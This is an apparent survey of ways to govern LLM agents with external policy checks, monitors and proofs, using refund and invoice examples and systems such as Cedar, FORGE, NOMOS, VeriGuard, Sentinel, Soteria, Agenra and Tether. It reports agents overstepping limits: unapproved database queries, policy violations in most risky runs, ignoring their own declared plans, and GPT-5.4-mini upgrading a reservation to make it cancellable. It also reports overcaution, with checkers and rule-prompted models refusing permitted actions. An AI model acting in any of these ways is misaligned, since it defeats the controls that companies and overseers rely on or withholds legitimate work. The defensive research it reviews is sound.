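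The contrast is weaker than 0 against 110 suggests. In half of the 110 runs, the software received a request that was already correct and ran the matching program without using a model, so success was close to guaranteed. The other 55 runs covered only eleven questions, each asked five times. The agents' models were also far weaker than the leading models of 2026, and Bray and colleagues acknowledge that a larger model or a different setup could do better. The study supports the narrower conclusion that asking a model to reinvent a calculation adds a way to fail when a company already has an approved method.

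Approved programs do not guarantee a correct answer either. If a user says "last week" to mean the past seven days, but the model chooses the previous calendar week, the system will give a precise and repeatable answer to the wrong question. People also have to write, test and maintain every program. The researchers do not know what share of real users' questions a collection of these programs would cover, which is probably what matters most to a company thinking of building one.

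### Plans that change during the run

A system can check a whole plan only if the plan exists before the agent acts. The main objection is that an agent in an unfamiliar setting can't write a whole plan in advance, because its next step depends on what it finds. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025), a guide to building agents that plan first, calls a plan written once "inherently brittle". It recommends a model call after every step to decide whether to continue, revise the plan or stop. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents for long tasks, associates fixed plans with predictable settings, and step-by-step planning and search with more uncertain ones.

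For well-defined tasks, the evidence favours fixed plans more than this objection implies. In *Do Agents Need to Plan Step-by-Step?*, Otani, Bhutani and colleagues (2026) tested four models on questions that require looking things up in databases or Wikipedia. Each model either wrote a complete plan and revised it only when a tool call failed, or chose one call at a time. Neither method was consistently more accurate, but complete plans generally used a third to half as many tokens. Choosing one call at a time also led to loops. On one set of questions, Gemini 3 Flash repeated the same call in 46% of tasks, compared with 6% when it planned ahead.

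The agents revised a plan only after a call failed, but many mistakes, such as misreading an invoice total, don't make any later call fail.

In *Do LLM Agents Execute the Plans They Declare?*, Oota, Herrera and colleagues (2026) compared fixed plans with plans that the model could revise after every step. They tested three models on four benchmarks, which included less predictable tasks such as web browsing, repairing software and doing household chores in a text simulation. The revisable plans did better in seven of the twelve comparisons and worse in five. Revising the plan helped all three models with the household chores, where an agent often has to search for things, but two models repaired software better with a fixed plan.

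The same researchers found that agents often don't follow their plans when they are free to ignore them. When the researchers put a model's own plan into its prompt and let it act one step at a time, the model carried out the steps in order in only 12% to 45% of runs on three of the benchmarks. These figures are rough, because the software that matched actions to steps agreed only modestly with human annotators, who agreed no better with each other. Even so, checking a plan is of little use unless software then controls which steps run, as it does in PlanCompiler.

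One reply to the objection is to recheck the plan after every revision. Xavier and colleagues say that their guarantees lapse if a workflow changes during a run and the software doesn't verify the new version. Rechecking need not be slow, since Agentproof's structural checks took about a tenth of a second on a graph of 5,000 steps.

The checker also needs a record of what the agent has already done. Suppose an agent pays an invoice, the reporting step fails, and the model writes a new plan that begins with the same payment. Each plan contains only one payment and passes every check, so the company pays twice.

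Even without a complete plan, software can check each action. *Look Before You Leap* (Althoubi, 2026) did this for shell commands, the typed instructions that control a computer. The checker caught 95.8% of invalid commands but also flagged 10% of valid ones. The checks on syntax and on whether the program exists caught half of the errors with no false alarms. However, checking actions one at a time can't reveal that two harmless steps are dangerous together.

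The other reply is to restrict the task. Bray and colleagues accept that planning during the run makes sense when finding the method is the task, as in open-ended research. But a company already knows the procedure for paying an invoice and loses little by fixing it in advance. Working out why an invoice does not match an order requires exploration, which an agent could do with read-only tools before passing its findings to the fixed payment procedure.

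### What a well-typed invoice plan guarantees

A well-typed plan keeps the raw scan of the 12,400 invoice out of the payment step. What else it guarantees depends on how specific the types are. If the payment step accepts any validated invoice record, a plan that skips approval is still well typed. The designer could instead make the payment step require an `ApprovedInvoice`, a type that only the approval step can produce. A plan without approval would then fail the type check, so the types would enforce part of the company's policy.

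However, an `ApprovedInvoice` for 2,400 has the same type as one for 12,400. The type does not show whether the software read the total correctly, whether the bank account belongs to the vendor, whether the company has already paid, or who approved the invoice. If a language model performs the approval step, as appears to happen in POLARIS, the type shows only that a model approved the invoice.

Using a second model to judge whether a plan makes sense may not help much. Oota and colleagues had a model rate the quality of plans for the household chores, and the ratings hardly predicted success, with no correlation above 0.18.

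Other systems check more than types. *Soteria* checks every possible route through a plan against the policies, *CaMeLoT* (2026) tracks where a plan's data comes from, and *Lean4Agent* (2026) verifies workflows, assuming that each model step works as intended. These checks depend on somebody stating the conditions correctly in a formal language, which models do unreliably. Dantas and colleagues cite a benchmark on which only 25% to 34% of model-written translations into a formal planning language had the right meaning.

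## Turning written rules into enforceable policies

Before software can enforce a company's rule, somebody has to rewrite the rule in a language that software can evaluate. An imaginary retailer's handbook might say, "Refunds over 500 need a manager's approval, and no customer may get more than 1,000 a day." The two halves need different treatment in software because the approval rule depends on a single refund, while the daily limit depends on every refund the customer has had that day.

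### The approval rule in Cedar

AWS, Amazon's cloud business, developed Cedar as an open-source language for permission rules. AWS's *Why Policy in Amazon Bedrock AgentCore chose Cedar for securing agentic workflows* uses refunds as an example, and the retailer's approval rule would look much like the policies there:

```
permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.input.refundAmount <= 500 };

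permit (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.managerApproved };
```

The first policy permits refunds of up to 500. The second permits any refund that a manager has approved. If the agent attempts an unapproved refund of 700, neither policy matches, so Cedar denies it by default.

Cedar also has `forbid` policies, which override every `permit` regardless of the order of policies in the file. If the retailer forbids refunds more than 90 days after the order, a refund on day 91 fails even with a manager's approval. Overriding can have unintended results. In an example from AWS, one policy permits refunds under 100 for gold customers and another forbids refunds under 500 for gold and platinum customers, so together they block every refund for gold customers.

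Cedar has no loops and stores nothing between requests. An evaluation therefore always finishes, usually in linear time, and identical requests always get the same decision. These restrictions also let software translate policies into mathematical formulas to look for mistakes in the policies.

Cedar's decision is only as reliable as the values it receives. The model sets the refund amount in its tool call, which is acceptable because the refund function will pay out the same number that Cedar checked. But `managerApproved` has to come from a system the model can't write to, such as the software in which managers click "approve". If it were an argument of the tool call, the model could set it to "true" itself. AWS makes the same distinction between an order quantity, which the model supplies, and a customer's status, which comes from a signed login token.

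Writing the rule as code also requires deciding details such as whether a limit is inclusive. AWS's refund policy permits amounts below 500, and the accompanying text describes it as denying refunds over 500. The code denies a refund of exactly 500, but the explanation doesn't cover that case. The retailer's handbook is clear on this point, but someone translating it into code could easily type `<` instead of `<=`.

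### The daily limit needs stored state

Cedar cannot add up a day's refunds because it remembers nothing. Other software has to keep each customer's total in a database, look it up before every refund and pass it to Cedar, which can then apply a third policy:

```
forbid (principal, action == Action::"ProcessRefund", resource)
when { context.refundedToday + context.input.refundAmount > 1000 };
```

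If a customer has already received 700 today and the agent attempts a refund of 400, the total would be 1,100, so the policy blocks the refund. Because the policy is a `forbid`, a manager's approval makes no difference.

The stored total can be wrong for reasons unrelated to Cedar. Suppose two agents each try to refund 600 to the same customer at the same time. Both look up a total of zero, both pass the check, and the customer receives 1,200. To prevent this, the database has to check the total and reserve the amount in one indivisible step, then release the reservation if the payment fails.

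The handbook sentence also leaves several questions open. "A day" could mean the past 24 hours or a calendar day, which would need a time zone. The limit may or may not include refunds that staff gave in a shop, and the retailer may want to let managers lift it. Somebody has to settle these questions before software can enforce the rule. Two refunds of 450 on the same day would escape approval, just as a split invoice would.

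### Policies on paths

A running total is a simple case of a rule that depends on history. Kaptein and colleagues propose a general form for such rules. A policy is a function that takes four inputs:

- the identity of the agent,
- the path so far, meaning the steps the agent has already taken in this run,
- the action it proposes next, and
- the state of the organisation, which includes what other agents have done.

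The function returns the probability that the action would violate the policy. The same inputs always give the same probability, and for a clear-cut rule like the daily limit it would be 0 or 1. Checking the limit requires the fourth input because a different agent may have already given the customer a refund.

In this scheme, ordinary access control is a policy that ignores the path, and a rule in a prompt isn't a policy because it evaluates nothing. Kaptein and colleagues give the example of a bank that must keep its advisory staff and traders apart. An advisory agent reads about a pending deal and delegates a task to a trading agent. Each agent stays within its own permissions, so only a policy that evaluates both paths would detect the problem. The paper is conceptual and reports no experiments, so it leaves open how well anyone could estimate the probabilities for less clear-cut rules.

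### FORGE: rules over a graph of influences

FORGE, a system by Palumbo and colleagues, applies rules that depend on what happened earlier in an agent's run. It records every message, tool call and tool result as a point in a graph, with arrows showing which earlier events may have influenced each later one. FORGE checks the company's rules against this graph before an action runs.

The rules are in Datalog, a language from database research in which each rule has the form "this holds if all of those hold". A simplified version of the retailer's approval rule might be:

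```
Approved(e) :- ManagerApproval(e).
Approved(e) :- DependsOn(e, d), Approved(d).
Deny(a) :- Refund(a), Over500(a), not Approved(a).
```

The sign `:-` means "if". The first line marks a manager's approval as approved. The second passes the mark along the arrows, from any marked event to the events it may have influenced. The third denies any refund over 500 that lacks the mark. A customer's message saying "your manager already agreed to this" creates no `ManagerApproval` event, so FORGE blocks the refund even if the model treats the claim as true.

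The second line refers to itself. This recursion is the main reason for using Datalog, since influence can pass through any number of steps. The paper's main example uses it to prevent leaks. An agent reads an untrusted document from a supplier, then a confidential file, and then tries to send an outside email. One mark spreads from the document and another from the file, and FORGE blocks any outside email that carries both.

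The arrows show only possible influence, because FORGE assumes that a model's output depends on every message in the history the model received. Palumbo and colleagues call extra arrows conservative because they may lead to more blocking. That is true for the leak rule, but extra arrows can make a rule that requires an approval block less. If a manager approved a refund for one customer earlier in a conversation, the approval mark would also reach a later refund for somebody else, and the simplified rule above would let it through. A safe version has to check that the approval names the same customer and the same amount. Palumbo and colleagues include a similar restriction in their approval policy for agents that query a US drug database, which requires the approval to belong to the same agent in the same session. Without enforcement, the agents made 40 unapproved queries in 15 runs, and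 with it they made none.

Rules on histories can also control the order of actions. In a test with a coding assistant, FORGE held back the upload of new code until security scans had covered every recent edit. Checks took a median of 0.19 milliseconds at the monitor when 32 agents ran at once. FORGE still couldn't enforce the daily limit on its own, because it looks up the graph for one session at a time and the customer may have had refunds in others. The total would presumably come from an outside data source, which FORGE lets rule writers connect.

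### Writing policies by hand

A person who knows Cedar could write the retailer's three policies in a few minutes. The work becomes difficult when a company has hundreds of policies and somebody changes one.

Cedar's analysis tool finds policies that always apply and policies that can never apply, such as one that requires a customer to be both gold and platinum because the author typed "and" instead of "or". It also compares the versions before and after a change. In one AWS example, a policy permits bulk discounts except on limited-edition products, and an editor narrows the exception to orders of more than 200 units. An order for 73 limited-edition units now gets the discount, which the old policy refused, even though the longer condition looks stricter. The tool reports that the new version is more permissive.

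None of these checks can determine whether 500 is the right number. AWS also offers a model that drafts Cedar policies from ordinary language, then checks that the draft refers to real tools and parameters and contains no impossible conditions. A draft with 5,000 in place of 500 would pass. AWS reports that the checks significantly improve accuracy but gives no figures. *Autoformalization of Agent Instructions into Policy-as-Code* (2026) adds a second model that judges whether the draft means the same as the source. This might catch the wrong number, but it brings back the unpredictability of model judges.

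### Compiling a policy document

Many companies already have their rules in a long document. *NOMOS* describes a compiler that turns such a document into a gate for tool calls. Ordinary code splits the document into clauses. A model then makes five attempts to turn each clause into candidate rules, choosing conditions from a fixed vocabulary that people prepared. The compiler keeps the rules that a majority of the attempts produced. The finished gate uses no model, and it takes facts only from tool results and the user's messages, never from the agent's claims.

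The compiler was tested on the airline and retail policies of τ²-bench, a set of simulated customer-service tasks. Many of the candidate rules could not have worked. Code that compared each rule with the list of tools found structural defects in 29 of 79 airline candidates and 7 of 53 retail candidates. The retail document, for example, requires the agent to authenticate the user at the start of a conversation. The model turned this into a rule that blocked all tools until the user was authenticated, including the two tools that do the authenticating, so no conversation could have got past that step. Other rules required the user's consent just to look up a flight, or checked an argument that the tool did not have. A stronger model made fewer such mistakes, but 6 of its 91 candidates still relied on an argument that did not exist.

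A rule can also run correctly but enforce the wrong policy. A telecom policy required agents to check that a bill was overdue before sending a payment request. The compiler produced a rule that forbade payment requests while a bill was overdue, which is the only time anyone should send one. The researchers caught the error by replaying old conversations through the gate. In the successful conversations, the rule would have blocked 47 of 49 payment requests. Replaying successful conversations is an easy and sensible test for any new policy, but it finds only rules that block too much, not rules that block too little or that the compiler never produced.

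Rules missing from the compiled set limited how many violations the gate prevented. To measure violations independently, the researchers wrote a separate set of rules by hand. On airline tasks, the share of data-changing actions that broke these rules fell from 66.3% without the gate to 2.6% with it. On retail tasks, it appeared to fall from 27.7% to 3.3%, but an audit found that the hand-written rules had missed two requirements, one about which card may receive a refund and one about exchanging an item for itself. Adding them changed the retail figures to 30.8% and 6.9%. The compiled rules also lacked both requirements, which accounted for 21 of the 40 retail violations that remained with the gate.

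NOMOS rejects any condition outside its fixed vocabulary, so the compiler could produce the retailer's daily limit only if someone had already defined a condition for daily totals.

FORGE can also start from a document, which a model translates into Datalog. Palumbo and colleagues then check that every requirement has at least one rule and that every rule has a source in the text. They say the translation itself has no formal guarantee.

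### Generating code and proving it

In *VeriGuard* (Miculicich, Parmar and colleagues, 2025), a model writes the policy as a Python function, along with a contract that states what must be true before and after the function runs. For the retailer, the contract might let the function return "allow" only if the amount is at most 500 or a manager has approved.

VeriGuard first looks for ambiguities in the user's request and asks about them. If no user is available, it picks the most plausible reading. It then generates tests and revises the code until the code passes. Finally, Nagini, a program that checks proofs about Python code, tries to prove that the function meets its contract for every input. If the proof fails, VeriGuard returns the error to the model for another attempt.

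This is a stronger check than anything in NOMOS, but it covers only the step from contract to code. A model wrote both, so if it misread "500" as "5,000" and used that number in both, the proof would still succeed. Miculicich and colleagues acknowledge that the proof means little unless the user confirms that the contract matches what the user wanted.

A language model is also used while the agent runs. The Python function needs an amount and an approval status, and in the experiments a model extracts these from the agent's text. If the model reads 700 as 70, the verified function will correctly allow a refund of 70 while the agent pays out 700. A company could avoid this by taking the values directly from the tool call, though this would be less flexible.

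With GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, all now old models, VeriGuard made every decision correctly on a test of access to hospital databases. On a test of rules for web agents, it was right 95% to 97% of the time and mostly erred by refusing permitted actions. It is hard to tell how much the proofs contributed, because when the researchers added VeriGuard's parts one at a time on a security benchmark, successful attacks fell to zero before they added the proof step.

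### Learning policies from past runs

Some companies have logs but no usable document. *AgentGuardian* (Abaev, Klimov and colleagues, 2026) derives policies from logs of runs in which the agent behaved properly. It groups similar tool inputs and describes each group with a text pattern. It also records the range of values such as processing time and time of day, and builds a graph of which tool followed which. A model helps tidy the patterns beforehand, but code makes the decisions at run time, blocking inputs that fit no pattern and tool sequences that are missing from the graph.

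The researchers built policies for a research assistant and an IT support agent from 60 normal runs each, and tested the policies on 20 misleading inputs and 80 normal ones. The policies caught 18 of the misleading inputs and wrongly rejected 8 of the normal ones. Half of the wrong rejections involved unusually long inputs or processing times. Policies built from only 10 runs had patterns so loose that they accepted practically any text.

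Learned patterns are also hard to read. The paper prints a policy for a tool that reads files, and the caption explains that it limits the agent to text files in two folders, named Cars and AI. The pattern in the policy is:

`\./(Cars/[^\s]*|AI/ai\-[^\s]*\-2025|[^\s]*)\.txt`

The vertical bars separate three alternatives. The third, `[^\s]*`, matches any run of characters without spaces, so the policy as printed permits a text file in any folder if its path contains no spaces. If specialists in access control can miss this in their own example, an IT department reviewing dozens of such patterns is likely to miss it too.

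A deeper problem is that logs show what an agent did, which may differ from what the company wants. A policy learned from them may block the first approved refund of 700 if none occurred during the learning period. It may treat unapproved refunds of 800 as normal if the agent made them regularly and nobody objected. The published policy format also cannot add up amounts, so it could not express the daily limit.

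| How the policy is produced | What gets checked beforehand | What does the checking | Does a model run at decision time? |
|---|---|---|---|
| By hand, in Cedar | Names and types, contradictions, conflicts, effects of changes | Cedar's validator and analysis tool | No |
| Compiled from a document (NOMOS) | Whether each rule can work, and how often it refuses calls in good past runs | Ordinary code | No |
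| Generated as code (VeriGuard) | Whether the code passes tests and meets its contract | Test software and Nagini | Yes, to extract the values |
| Learned from past runs (AgentGuardian) | Whether odd runs got into the learning data | Frequency thresholds or IT staff | No |

In all four, a person still has to confirm that the policy means what the company intended.

### How often translations are wrong

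The best-known measurement of translation errors comes from planning rather than access control. *Planetarium* (Zuo, Piedrahita Velez and colleagues, 2024) tests how well models translate descriptions of simple tasks, such as stacking blocks, into PDDL, a formal language for planning problems. A PDDL problem file lists the objects, the starting situation and the goal, and a separate program, the planner, works out the steps.

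Of the files that GPT-4o wrote, 96.1% had valid syntax and a planner could solve 94.4%, but only 24.8% described the right task. So for about three quarters of the solvable files, the planner solved the wrong problem. The range of 25% to 34% that Dantas and colleagues cite comes from this benchmark.

Checking that a file describes the right task is difficult because different files can describe the same task. Zuo and colleagues turn each file into a graph of objects and facts, adding any missing facts that must be true whenever the goal is reached. Then they test whether the objects in one graph can be matched with those in the other so that all the facts agree. If the description asks for a tower of three blocks without naming them, any three will do. The method needs special code for each type of task and covers only three types.

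These percentages date from 2024 and should not be applied to refund rules, which are usually shorter than a description of a dozen blocks. The gap between valid and correct files persists with newer models. *Grounded Evaluation and Repair for NL-to-PDDL Problem Generation* (Rosa, Santos et al., September 2026) tests a system that gives the model up to three attempts, with feedback from a planner, several automatic checks and a second model acting as critic. Most of the experiments used the small GPT-4.1-mini, but with GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.7, too, files often passed all the checks and still differed from the reference. For some task types, the study could compare only the structure of the files, so some of those differences may be harmless.

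Work on access rules provides more direct evidence, although much of it measures whether the generated policies are valid. *Structured Decomposition for Reliable LLM-Generated Access Control Policies* (2026) used Claude to translate 372 written policies into Rego, another widely used policy language. With a single plain prompt, 20.7% of the results compiled. A pipeline that first broke each policy into parts and checked them raised this to 54.0%, and nearly all of those also passed automatic tests. The paper notes that passing the tests does not prove that a policy has the intended meaning. The plain prompt is also a rather weak baseline because it gave the model no information about the system's data.

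Newer models still make basic mistakes in Cedar. In *AutoCedar* (2026), models had to write the policies and the schema, the file that defines which users, actions and data exist. Haiku 4.5 mostly failed to produce a readable schema. GPT-5.5 made fewer errors but failed every task that involved tags, a Cedar feature.

A policy that does not compile is a nuisance but fairly safe, because someone will notice, whereas one that compiles but wrongly permits refunds up to 5,000 can run for months undetected.

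### Facts the agent never sees

Even a correct rule fails if nobody supplies the facts it depends on. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (Wu and Gong, 2026) studies this with PhantomPolicy, a benchmark set in a company's email and file-sharing system. In one case, a user asks the agent to share the onboarding folder with a new engineer. One of the folder's three files, the "Team Reference Sheet", contains pay information and is restricted to HR and managers, but nothing the agent can see indicates this.

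The benchmark has 60 risky cases like this one and 60 safe ones. The researchers ran five models on them: GPT-5.4, two smaller GPT-5 models, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Claude Opus 4.6. In 286 of the 300 risky runs, the agent broke company policy. The agent's instructions were to be proactive and avoid unnecessary questions, which encouraged these violations.

The researchers then put the company's general rules into the prompt, still without the facts about particular files and people. Violations fell to 122 of 300. The effect varied greatly between models. Claude Sonnet 4.6 broke policy in 15 of 60 cases and GPT-5.4 nano in 51. The models still could not know which file was restricted, so presumably violations fell because the rules made them more cautious. In the safe cases, the study counts violations but not refusals, so it does not show how much legitimate work the more cautious models declined.

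Wu and Gong also built an external check, Sentinel, which has the missing facts. It keeps a graph of the company's people, documents and projects, including who may read each file and who has left. When the agent proposes an action, Sentinel applies it to a temporary copy of the graph and tests seven conditions, for example that no internal document reaches an outside recipient. It then allows the action, blocks it or asks for clarification.

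Sentinel classified 93.0% of the runs correctly. It blocked 267 of the 304 violations (the 286 plus 18 in supposedly safe cases), missed 37, and stopped 5 harmless runs. In 10 of the 37 misses it had asked for clarification, which the researchers did not count as catching the violation. A simple filter that looked for sensitive words and figures in the visible text caught only 122. The comparison favours Sentinel, because its makers also wrote the benchmark and gave it complete information. They also applied it to finished runs, so the agents could not react to a refusal.

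Real companies don't have complete information, so the researchers ran a separate analysis with parts of Sentinel's graph missing. Sentinel caught every violation with the full graph, 87% on average when a random tenth of the people and documents were missing, and 52% when half were missing. Removing only the labels that mark people and files as internal or external cut the figure to 40%. Wu and Gong conclude that gathering these facts and keeping them current is harder than reasoning about the rules.

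The retailer has the same problem on a smaller scale. Its daily limit fails if refunds from the shops reach the database only at night, and its approval rule fails if the list of managers still includes someone who has left.

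## What has been proved about governed agents

Unlike testing, a proof can cover everything an agent might do, including runs of any length and anything the model might write, as long as its assumptions hold. Several 2026 papers contain such proofs, most of which build on the same short argument.

### The basic argument

Take a shop that never refunds more than 500 on one order. Every refund goes through a monitor, which adds the proposed amount to the total already refunded and admits the refund only if the result is at most 500. An induction proves that the total never exceeds 500:

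1. At the start the total is 0, so the rule holds.
2. Suppose the rule holds after some number of steps. The next step either leaves the total alone or is a refund that the monitor admitted. If it leaves the total alone, the rule still holds. If it is a refund, the monitor has already checked that the new total is at most 500.
3. The rule therefore holds after every step.

In symbols, *I(s₀)* holds for the starting state, and each step from *s* to *s′* either changes nothing that the rule depends on or follows a successful check of *I(s′)*. So *I(sₙ)* holds for every *n*.

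The argument assumes nothing about the model, which may hallucinate, follow a hidden instruction or propose the same refund a thousand times. It does assume that:

- the rule is true at the start,
- every refund passes through the monitor, as Anderson required of a reference monitor,
- the monitor's total matches the money the shop has paid out,
- nothing changes the total between the check and the refund, and
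- the monitor's code does what the proof describes, and nobody can alter it.

As with VeriGuard's proofs, somebody still has to confirm that 500 is the right limit.

*Provably Auditable and Safe LLM Agents from Human-Authored Ontologies* (Sterling, 2026) proves a general version for a design called Agentic Redux. A run depends on unpredictable things, such as the model's replies, the tools' results and the order in which agents act. The proof collects these in one list and treats it as fixed before the run begins. This makes the run deterministic, so the induction works. The theorem holds for every possible list, so it covers every possible run.

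### Two refunds at the same moment

Simultaneous refunds can break this cap just as they can break a daily limit. If two agents each propose a refund of 300 on the same order at the same moment, both checks read a total of 0 and the shop pays out 600. The second step of the induction fails because one refund changes the total between the other refund's check and its payment.

The same thing can happen when the agents keep separate records. In Sterling's example, a system has a budget of $100,000. One agent may spend $45,000 and another $60,000, and each sees only its own spending. Either purchase is fine alone, but together they exceed the budget. Database researchers call this write skew.

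Sterling encountered a related problem in medical billing. Arizona's public health insurance covers up to three detailed drug tests in 90 days for a patient who has been abstinent for more than 90 days. After a positive result, the limit becomes one every seven days. Suppose a patient has a detailed test on March 23, and a quick test on March 26 finds opioids. The clinic orders another detailed test that day to confirm the result. A billing agent that still has the old abstinence record will wrongly conclude that the insurance covers the second detailed test.

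In Agentic Redux, agents can only propose changes. A component called the meta-agent, which is an ordinary list of checks and not itself an agent, takes one proposal at a time. It works out the state that would result and checks that state against every rule before accepting the change. The formal model has no simultaneous steps. If two proposals arrive together, the meta-agent handles them one after the other, and the theorem covers either order. The theorem does not cover a deployment that runs several copies of the meta-agent without a shared lock.

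The guarantee also changes when a rule sends a proposal to a human. The human may approve a change that breaks other rules, so the extended theorem holds only if every change they approve preserves them all. The theorem also assumes that other activity stops while the human decides, which is reasonable for one patient's treatment but would be awkward for a shop with hundreds of refunds a day.

A second theorem is that every decision adds exactly one entry to the log, nothing else adds any, and no step alters an earlier entry. When the meta-agent rejects a proposal, the entry names the first rule the proposal would have broken. According to the main text, the entry for an accepted proposal contains the new state and a proof that the rules hold. In the formal definition, however, it contains little more than the action, the time and the verdict, so an auditor would have to replay the actions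 to recover the state. The theorem applies only to the log in the formal model, so someone with access to the disk could still edit the log file.

The proofs are about a typed lambda calculus, a miniature programming language used to reason about programs. Sterling estimates that a language model wrote about 90% of the appendix containing them, and reports catching errors in earlier versions. Software checks the proofs for the other systems in this section, but readers have to check these themselves, although the main induction is not much longer than the one above. Sterling also recommends an extra layer of monitoring around each agent, because real software has bugs that the theorems don't cover.

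### Why a monitor can't finish the job

A monitor of this kind can only allow or block an action, so it can enforce only safety properties. *Tether* (Sistla, Solko-Breslin and colleagues, 2026) cites Schneider's 2000 work on enforceable policies for this limit.

A safety property requires that something bad never happens, such as a refund above the cap. A run that breaks this rule does so at a particular action, which the monitor can block. A liveness property requires that something good eventually happens, such as an entitled customer getting a refund. While the customer is waiting, the run hasn't broken this rule, because the refund may come later, so there is no bad action to block. A deadline would make the delay visible, but blocking actions wouldn't produce a refund.

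A monitor that blocks everything satisfies every safety rule, but no customer gets any money. In *Agenra*, Shivakumar, Priya and Gao (2026) search separately for runs that complete the task. They do this because, in their example, an agent has to email a report and "rejecting every send would also fail the task".

Rules that compare different runs are also hard to enforce. "The supplier learns nothing about salaries" means that the supplier would have received the same messages if the salaries had been different. A monitor observes only one run, so it can't check this directly. It can enforce a stricter rule, such as sending the supplier nothing once the agent has read the salary file, but that also blocks some harmless messages.

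### Proving a plan before the first call

*Soteria* proves properties of the agent's plan to provide some of the guarantees that a monitor can't. The model writes the plan as a graph of steps with conditions on its branches. Dafny, a program that tries to prove statements about code automatically, then checks that every call meets the tool's stated requirements, that the plan can't get stuck at a branch where no condition holds, and that every route through the plan obeys the policy.

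The running example is an airline whose agents must check that a customer hasn't already flown part of a trip before cancelling it. The formal rule requires every cancellation to come after a check on the same reservation that returned "true". In the paper's flawed plan, the agent looks up the reservation, works out how long ago the customer booked, and cancels if it was within 24 hours. Dafny follows every path through the plan and keeps a log of the calls. On one path, the log contains a cancellation but no check, so the proof fails. The model then gets an explanation and can try again, up to eight times in the experiments.

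The model can still depart from a plan that passes, so a monitor checks each call against the same rules during the run. The paper traces what happens if the model skips the check:

| Call the model proposes | Monitor's response |
|---|---|
| Look up reservation RES123 | Allows it |
| Cancel RES123 | Blocks it and explains that the flown check must come first |
| Check that no flight has been flown | Allows it; the tool returns "true" |
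| Cancel RES123 | Allows it |

Dafny proves that any run that follows a fully verified plan obeys the rules, provided that the tools behave as their contracts describe. Plans can't contain loops. If a tool's result contradicts its contract, Soteria aborts the run, but only after the tool has executed, so its side effect may be permanent. The monitor is ordinary code that compares each proposed call with the log, so its guarantee comes from the basic argument rather than from Dafny.

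An experiment on 50 airline tasks suggests that the monitor provides most of the protection. Verifying the plans without a monitor reduced violations only from 13 to 10 with GPT-5.4-mini, and from 27 to 24 with Gemini 3 Flash. With the monitor there were no violations. The argument implies this result, because the researchers counted violations using the same rules that the monitor enforces. They also corrected some of those rules and added missing ones while auditing the results.

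The plan may matter more for completing tasks, since it gives the model a way forward after an action is blocked. With Claude Opus 4.6, the full system completed 88% of the airline tasks without a violation, compared with 56% for the best alternative. Plans can also include duties that a monitor can't enforce, such as reading a file back after writing it. Dafny checks that every successful route through the plan includes the duty. The model may still skip it, and the monitor doesn't check for unfinished duties until the end of the task, when it can only report them.

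The airline rules have gaps. The rule about flown trips accepts any earlier check, however old, so a check from before take-off would still count after the plane had left. In one run without a guard, GPT-5.4-mini upgraded a reservation to business class, which made it eligible for cancellation, and then cancelled it. The researchers call this a workaround that the airline's policy does not permit, but their formal eligibility rule accepts any reservation that an earlier lookup showed as business class. An agent that upgraded the reservation, looked it up again and ran the flown check would apparently pass.

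### Permissions that run out

Agenra deals with permissions that earlier calls use up. In the main example, an agent has to send Alice the public part of a private report, once. The policy specifies which directory lookup supplies her address and requires the `Sanitize` tool to produce the text. The monitor deducts the one permitted send before it calls the mail tool, so a failed attempt still counts. This prevents a duplicate when it is unclear whether the first email went out, but it also means Alice gets nothing if the mail server was down.

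Lists of such permissions can behave strangely when somebody edits them. For each call, the monitor uses up the first permission on the list that fits. Suppose an agent may delete two files, A and B, once each, and an administrator widens the first permission:

| | First permission | Second permission | Delete A, then B | Delete A twice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before | B, once | A, once | Works | Second deletion blocked |
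| After | A or B, once | A, once | Deletion of B blocked | Works |

After the edit, deleting A uses up the first permission and leaves none for B. Although the administrator only added a permission, the edit broke a legitimate task and made a forbidden one possible.

A better rule for choosing permissions can't solve this in general. Suppose one permission covers A or B, another covers A or C, and the agent starts with A. The monitor has to choose a permission for A before the next call arrives. If it uses the first, a later call for B will fail, and if it uses the second, a later call for C will fail.

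Shivakumar and colleagues prove that a policy still allows every sequence of calls it allowed before, however long, after someone raises a limit, adds permissions at the end of the list, or reorders permissions that never fit the same call. The proof is another induction, which compares the old and new policies side by side and shows that after each call the new policy still has enough left to cover whatever the old one would allow next.

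For many other edits, software suggests how to match the two policies' counters, and Lean, a language for writing programs and machine-checked proofs, verifies the match. The researchers wrote 51 edits to test the checks, which approved all 21 that preserved the existing tasks and none of the 30 that didn't. An approved edit isn't necessarily safe. For example, raising the limit on emails to Alice from one to two preserves every existing task but also allows a second email.

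Another theorem is that no outgoing message can contain material from a confidential source unless that material has passed through a release tool the company trusts, such as `Sanitize`. It is assumed, rather than proved, that `Sanitize` removes the secrets.

The functions verified in Lean are the same ones that check live calls, which closes a common gap between a proof and the software people run. However, the system also relies on Python code that has not been proved correct. This code translates the policy, passes each call to Lean and runs the tools. If it passed on the wrong recipient, the verified functions would apply the policy correctly but approve the wrong email. The proofs also assume that calls happen one at a time, and the theorem about edits assumes that outside services give the same answers under both policies.

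The example also shows how hard it is to write down everything a task requires. The researchers' original policy let the agent send Alice any public text. They added a rule that the text must come from `Sanitize`, but the agent could still run `Sanitize` on an attacker's text and send Alice the result. They then restricted what the agent may pass to `Sanitize`, which prevented this. The proofs were correct at every stage because they covered only the rules the researchers had written so far.

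### When nobody knows what a command will do

In the systems so far, the agent calls named functions whose effects someone has described. But a coding agent often works in a terminal, where one short command can start a script that reads a hundred files and contacts a server. Sistla and colleagues built Tether to find out what a command does before its effects become permanent.

Tether runs each command in a disposable layer on top of the file system and holds back its network requests. It records the command's system calls (requests to the operating system) and translates them into a few simple actions, such as copying or uploading a file. If the policy allows every action, Tether makes the file changes permanent and releases the network requests. Otherwise it discards both.

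Suppose an agent uploads a harmless report, overwrites the report with a confidential inventory of the company's servers, and runs the same upload command again. Tether allows the first upload and blocks the second, because overwriting the report gives it the inventory's "sensitive" label. A filter that looked only at the command would treat both uploads alike.

The main theorem establishes seven guarantees for a policy of 24 rules. They hold for every sequence of allowed actions, whatever its length. One is that an agent that starts without secret data never takes any into its context, the text the model works from. Another is that sensitive data reaches only local machines and the application's own services. A language model wrote the proofs and Lean checked them, so their validity doesn't depend on the model being reliable.

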